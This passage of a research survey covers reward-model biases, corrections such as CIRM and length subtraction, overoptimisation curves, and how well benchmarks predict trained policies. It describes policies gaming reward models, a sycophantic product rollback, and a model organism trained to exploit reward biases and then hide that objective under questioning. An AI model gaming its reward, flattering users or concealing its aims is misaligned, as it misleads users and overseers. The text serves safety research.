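|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Two heads removed the preference about as well as deletion did, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method's target, a preference of 50%, may be wrong. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, people chose structured answers about nine times in ten. For questions like those, a reward model with no preference for lists is further from human preferences than a biased one. The retest also used the same kind of counterfactual pair and the same two features, so it can't show whether the quality head learned to favour some other format, such as headings.

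Bharadwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned a reward model on counterfactual pairs in which the version with the unwanted attribute loses. This left overall RewardBench performance about the same and lowered the model's average disagreement rate with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained. Human votes are a better target than 50%, but the test also used counterfactual pairs for the same attributes, so it was closer to the training than Wu and colleagues' unfamiliar edits were.

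### Teaching a reward model when confidence is deserved

Removing a preference altogether would be a mistake for confidence, which helps the user when an answer is right. Leng and colleagues therefore fine-tune a reward model to favour high confidence scores on winning answers and low ones on losing answers. Each training example has four versions, because both the winner y_w and the loser y_l appear with a high and a low score:

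loss = −log σ(r(y_w, high) − r(y_w, low)) − log σ(r(y_l, low) − r(y_l, high))

Neither term compares the winner with the loser, so this loss alone can't teach a model which answer is better. Leng and colleagues used it to adjust a reward model that had already learned this. Afterwards, the model preferred low confidence on RewardBench's losing answers, and its choices between answers without confidence scores hardly changed. The confidence test took the same form as the training, with the same line added to each answer. They did not test whether the model still penalised phrases such as "I'm not sure".

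They also trained policies on the scores and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the confidence a policy states and how often it is right. The table gives this gap in percentage points for policies based on Llama 3 8B that answered without showing their reasoning:

| Questions | Ordinary training | Confidence prompts, original reward model | Confidence prompts, adjusted reward model |
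|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in every comparison. The improvement was clear on the first two sets, but the policy remained badly overconfident on the others. On GSM8K, it answered only 12% of the questions correctly without showing its work. These questions have known answers, so they are a better retest than RewardBench's rejected responses, some of which are sound.

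### Correcting the score without retraining

Leng and colleagues also propose a version that leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence line from an answer, scores the rest and then adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

Here m is a running average of recent rewards and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m = 1, an answer with a score of 3 gets 4.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at a confidence of 0.2. An answer with a score of −1 gets −2.6 at the higher confidence and 0.2 at the lower. The policy therefore gains by stating high confidence only when its answer scores above the running average.

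An answer can score above average and still be false. If the reward model gives 3 points to a fluent falsehood, the policy gains reward by expressing certainty in it. Calibration improved on TruthfulQA anyway, with a gap of 34.9 points, but the method can't correct errors that the reward model doesn't detect.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, which changes a reward model's internal activity while it scores an answer. CIRM finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with the answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words shared with the prompt. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so it no longer responds to differences between answers. This affects less than 2% of the model's neurons.

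The paper compares CIRM with LWR, a method that estimates how much of each score depends on length and subtracts it. The following are results for the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the plainer style in the easy condition and the more elaborate style in the hard condition:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| LWR | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
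| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

LWR raised the hard score by 30 points but lowered the easy score by 29 and the normal score slightly. LWR had replaced the model's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, without making it better at finding errors. This problem did not show up on RewardBench, where LWR raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so a developer who had used only that benchmark would have considered the correction a success.

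CIRM avoided this overcorrection but had very little effect. For a second reward model, GRM, it raised the hard score from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered the easy score by half a point. The settings chosen for FsfairX changed only about 1,900 neurons, compared with 21,000 for GRM, which may explain why FsfairX's hard score did not improve. Training Llama 3 8B on preferences labelled by the corrected models raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 1.7 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for GRM. But the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is itself strongly biased toward certain formats.

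### Adding a fact check to the preference score

None of these corrections supplies facts that a reward model lacks. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that adds the results of separate checks to the preference score:

total = λr(x, y) + w₁a₁(x, y) + w₂a₂(x, y)

Here a₁ measures factual correctness, a₂ measures whether the answer follows the instructions, and λ and the w's are weights. The system checks facts by gathering evidence on the points where two answers differ.

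Suppose a false answer about a medicine has a preference score of 3.0 and a true one has 2.2. If the fact check gives the true answer 1 and the false answer 0, giving the check a weight of 1 raises the true answer to 3.2, above the false one. A weight of 0.5 raises it only to 2.7, so the false answer still ranks higher. The spread of scores differs between reward models, so a weight that works for one may be too small for another. Amatya and colleagues' relevance term had little effect for a similar reason.

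A large weight instead makes the system depend on the checker, which may reject true claims that are hard to document. A retest should therefore include true but obscure claims and false claims with plausible sources, as well as the kinds of errors the developers had in mind.

### Retesting with an unfamiliar probe

Zhang and colleagues ran an unfamiliar probe on another group's repair. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that its developers had retrained to remove several biases, but formatting was not explicitly among them. The figures show how often each model preferred the version of an answer that had the feature:

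| Feature | FsfairX | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84% |
| Emojis | 15% | 28% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

Retraining weakened the reward model's preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists. It also turned a slight preference for an affirmative tone into a clear preference against it. Nobody knows which of the new training pairs caused these changes. A test limited to the biases the developers had targeted would have missed the changes.

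Resisting the original attack is weak evidence that a reward model has been repaired. The model may have learned to recognise that attack's typical answers while keeping the underlying flaw. The attack may also have failed, as Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search did against Qwen's process reward model. Running a fresh search against the repaired model, as Bukharin and colleagues did, is a harder test than reusing old answers, but it can still miss kinds of failure that the search is bad at finding.

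A better test would hold back whole kinds of failure. If a developer has found ten, they could train on seven and test on the other three. Holding back random examples of all ten would mostly measure how well the model scores kinds of failure it was trained on. The test should also include good answers that resemble the failures, such as a correct short answer or a justified "I'm certain", because an overcorrected model will score these too low.

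## What probe results say about training with a reward model

Even an unfamiliar probe tests a reward model on answers that a researcher chose. During training, the policy generates the answers, and it generates more of whatever scores well. So a developer still needs to know whether probe results predict how the trained policy will behave.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues published the standard measurements in October 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label data, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

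To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they took the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

d = √KL

The average is over answers that the optimised policy writes. The KL divergence is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and 1 if the optimised policy is about 2.7 times as likely as the initial policy to write each of those answers.

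The gold reward R followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α controls how steeply true quality rises at first, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects errors on out-of-distribution answers. β fell smoothly as they made the reward models larger.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers sampled:

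KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to sampling about 147 answers. Sampling 60,000 gives a lower gold reward than sampling 16, but the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

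Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results when they tested it at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

The two curves can't be compared at the same d, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. When the researchers plotted the gold reward against the tested model's reward, the two methods looked more alike. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

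The experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes. If the gold model gave a fluent falsehood a high score, the experiment counted it as high quality. The curves therefore show how far a reward model departs from its labels under optimisation, and its departure from the truth could be larger.

### Later tests of the curves

That study used small models from the GPT-3 generation, but researchers have since found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error, so the data support a rise and fall but don't settle the exact equation. Correcting the training objective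 for length did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias doesn't necessarily make further optimisation safe.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not find a clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one in September 2026, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and tested reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion:

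gain in gold reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Raising M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M, so the largest possible gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm. The rule fitted the experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%. It suggests collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward model safe for heavy optimisation.

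True quality does not always rise and then fall during optimisation. Wahi cites work in which it rose throughout, fell from the start, or fell and then recovered. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates answers that optimisation can reach.

Validation results can also be misleading for generative reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before judging beat answer-only ones on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy was optimised against them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots whole training runs for policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and shows early gains followed by late reversals. Each curve is a single run, so the timing of a reversal could differ in a repeat. The paper also warns that summarising each run by its best checkpoint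 hides the reversals.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy with it and test the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Researchers have therefore checked whether benchmark scores predict how well the trained policy performs.

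Liu and colleagues checked whether RM-Bench scores predict policy performance, using four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset. They used policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on mathematics, programming and safety. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and policy performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, where 1 would be perfect.

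The paper's abstract calls the RM-Bench correlation strong, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-values of 0.07 and 0.51 are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of the three areas. If those points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to tell which benchmark predicts better. The real uncertainty is greater because the 12 points come from only four reward models, so they aren't independent.

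Another of their results is more relevant to format gaming. Reward models that did better on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons produced policies whose benchmark results depended less on length and Markdown. We hope to see this from a style probe, but this result is also based on only four policies.

Malik and colleagues had much more data for RewardBench 2. Each of 113 reward models chose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, and the benchmark's factuality section predicted that quality best.

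RewardBench 2 was much less useful with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones, which averaged around 60 on the tasks. Performance dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advised developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

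The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-16 draws every candidate from the unchanged policy and reaches a KL divergence of only 1.84, while reinforcement learning can move the policy to answers unlike any in the benchmark. Picking the best of 16 is also close to the benchmark's task of picking the best of four. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good.

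*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different training results, though one pair of runs can't show how often this happens.

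Other studies mostly agree. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, but performance varied widely between reward models of similar accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that better RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward largely by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

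*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are higher than the correlations for the two rival benchmarks in the paper. But all the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models. With six models, a correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

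These findings seem to conflict with weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. But Gao and colleagues' reward models all shared one architecture and one source of labels, while the two in *R-Align* came from different developers. Accuracy is probably more useful for comparing versions of one reward model than for choosing between unrelated ones.

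Researchers also agree on some ways to make benchmarks more predictive. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, for a fixed budget, adding answers per prompt helped more than adding prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* compares each correct solution with many wrong ones and reports that its scores correlate strongly with the performance of optimised policies, while RewardBench's correlate weakly. It also recommends keeping winning and losing answers as alike as possible, which is the reason to use counterfactual pairs. But a benchmark built only to predict overoptimisation could be too narrow. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) advises treating the degree of overoptimisation as a useful tool, not the end goal.

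### Why a policy may ignore a large bias and amplify a small one

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ranking accuracy. To predict what happens to one attribute, such as agreement with a false belief, we need to know how much extra reward it earns and how often the policy already produces it. Shapira and colleagues derive the relationship. For weak optimisation,

change in frequency ≈ t × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the attribute − average reward without it)

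Here p is the share of the initial policy's answers that have the attribute, and t is the strength of optimisation, which is 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty. If p is close to 0, the change is close to 0 even when the difference in reward is large. The change is greatest when about half of the initial policy's answers have the attribute.

For stronger optimisation, suppose that the attribute adds b points to answers that are otherwise scored alike. The best possible policy under the KL penalty then has its odds of producing the attribute multiplied by e^(tb). Two invented attributes show what this means:

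| Share of answers before training | Extra reward | Share at t = 5 | Share at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 54% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 2.5 | 0.03% | 99% |

The common attribute spreads even though its bonus is small. The 99% figure for the rare attribute applies to an ideal optimiser that takes every possible answer into account, but a real training run learns only from answers that the policy samples. If it samples a million, the chance that even one has the rare attribute is about 0.1%, so the policy would probably never receive the bonus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text with some of the biases they found may be very far from what the starting policy writes. Triple spaces between words could be one such bias.

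Apologies, by contrast, are already common in chatbot answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologetic answers highly, and presents this as a cause of overoptimisation.

An attribute that lowers the average reward can still become more common during training. Suppose it lowers the reward by 0.5 points in 99% of answers but raises it by 5 points in the remaining 1%, while answers without it all score 0. Its average effect is about −0.45, so a probe that measured only bias strength would not reveal anything to exploit. At an optimisation strength of t = 0.5, the attribute becomes rarer, as the average suggests. At t = 1, it becomes more common, because the policy concentrates on the few answers where it raises the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in theory. This is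 another reason to look at the whole spread of reward changes and to test at the optimisation strength that training will use.

The experiments found that the difference in reward between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. This supports probing better than the benchmark correlations do, because it links one measured preference to the same behaviour after optimisation. But the prediction requires the policy's own answers. An edited answer that the policy would never write can show that the reward model gives a bonus, but not how often the policy could get it.

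### A policy that had read about the biases

A policy might also start producing a rare attribute because its training data describes that attribute as one reward models favour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a policy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their work, published by Anthropic, reproduces an earlier model the company built to test whether auditors could discover a hidden objective.

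The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or for giving a country's population in brackets. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited. They labelled the answers with the highest counts as winners and those with the lowest as losers, then trained the Llama model directly on these pairs.

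The policy increasingly exploited both the biases that the pairs rewarded and five that the researchers had kept out of this stage of training. When they instead trained the policy only to imitate high-scoring answers, the behaviour spread less well to the withheld biases. After a further round of training taught it to hide its objective, the policy still exploited the biases but almost stopped admitting this under automated questioning.

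The setup was very artificial. In place of a reward model, a language model classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, so the reward was for exploitation itself and not for quality that a biased reward model had misjudged. The researchers also used special instructions to make some of the sampled answers exploit more biases than others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary preference training produces such a policy, or how often it might.

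It does show that a policy can go from exploiting rewarded biases to exploiting others it has only read about. An attribute's absence from the starting policy's samples is therefore less reassuring than the formula suggests, because training on related biases could make the attribute more common. Asking the finished policy about its objective would not be a reliable check either.

### When the reward changes after the tests

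The best-known case from a released product is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model too sycophantic, a problem its pre-release tests had failed to prevent. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes regressions in behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals in post-training.

Changing the weights can make the combined reward favor a worse answer even if none of the individual signals has changed. Suppose a reward model scores a polite correction 1 point above an answer that flatters the user, while a signal based on immediate user approval scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the approval signal has a weight of 0.5, the correction scores 0.25 points higher overall. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher. Someone who tested only the reward model would miss this change because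 its scores are the same in both cases.

A probe should score answers with the complete reward that training will use, including any penalties and signals from users. A passing result applies only to that combination, so the developer needs to repeat the probe after changing a weight or adding a signal.

### What a failed or passed probe justifies

A failed probe shows that the reward model gives some answers undeserved reward, but this doesn't by itself rule out using the model. The next step is to sample answers from the policy the developer intends to train and count how many have the attribute the probe tested. If the attribute is common, even a small bonus for it is a good reason to repair the reward model or optimise less. If it never appears, best-of-n can't select it, and reinforcement learning is less likely to find it. Confidently wrong answers are more concerning than strange spacing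 because ordinary policies already write them.

A reward model that passes may still have biases outside the attributes, prompts and answers that the researchers tried. Wang and colleagues found biases in 7 of their 20 topics and inferred that their search had probably missed others, though they doubt that it missed any obvious and pervasive ones.

The more optimisation pressure a reward model will face, the more answers a developer should check before passing it. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance that best-of-n will pick a bad answer, and any bad answer with a certain flaw outscores all the good ones. For n = 16, the flaw must occur in no more than about 0.32% of the policy's answers. To be 95% confident of this, the developer would have to check about 935 random answers and find no flaw. The required number is generally about 58 times n, so for n = 1,000 it is about 58,000.

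This calculation assumes that the flaw is equally common for every prompt and that the checker never misses it. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the policy's answers change during training. An adversarial search can find rare failures with far fewer checks than random sampling, but a search that finds none doesn't give a comparable bound on how common they are.

The same results can therefore support some uses and not others. A reward model with high accuracy and a clean random sample may be a reasonable choice for picking the best of 16 answers. For a long reinforcement learning run, the developer would also want an adversarial search that found no exploits, a reward model built on the same language model as the policy, and a short trial run. Before training starts, the developer can also write down which biases they expect the policy to exploit, as *CriticHack* (2026)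 does for robots trained with visual rewards. Checking those predictions afterwards tests both the probes and the policy.

### Monitoring with an independent measure

The reward alone isn't enough to detect overoptimisation during training, because it rises whether or not the answers improve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on an imperfect reward. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

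An independent test would have revealed the problem early:

| Training step (of 476) | Reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The fall from step 15 to step 30 is only about five questions and could be chance. By step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training, the policy was answering 14 fewer questions correctly. The logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007, so a limit on distance from the starting policy would probably not have stopped the run.

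A developer who sees such a fall can stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, or collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much retraining would help. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the predicted gold reward by βd log k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each extra round helps less than the one before. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

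The choice of measure matters as much as how often the developer checks it. For factual questions, comparing the model's answers with known answers works well, provided the known answers are not also used to compute the reward. For style, the developer can count words, headings and bold phrases, and have people compare answers from different checkpoints. A second reward model costs less than human comparisons, but if it learned from similar preferences to the first, both scores may rise while the answers get worse.
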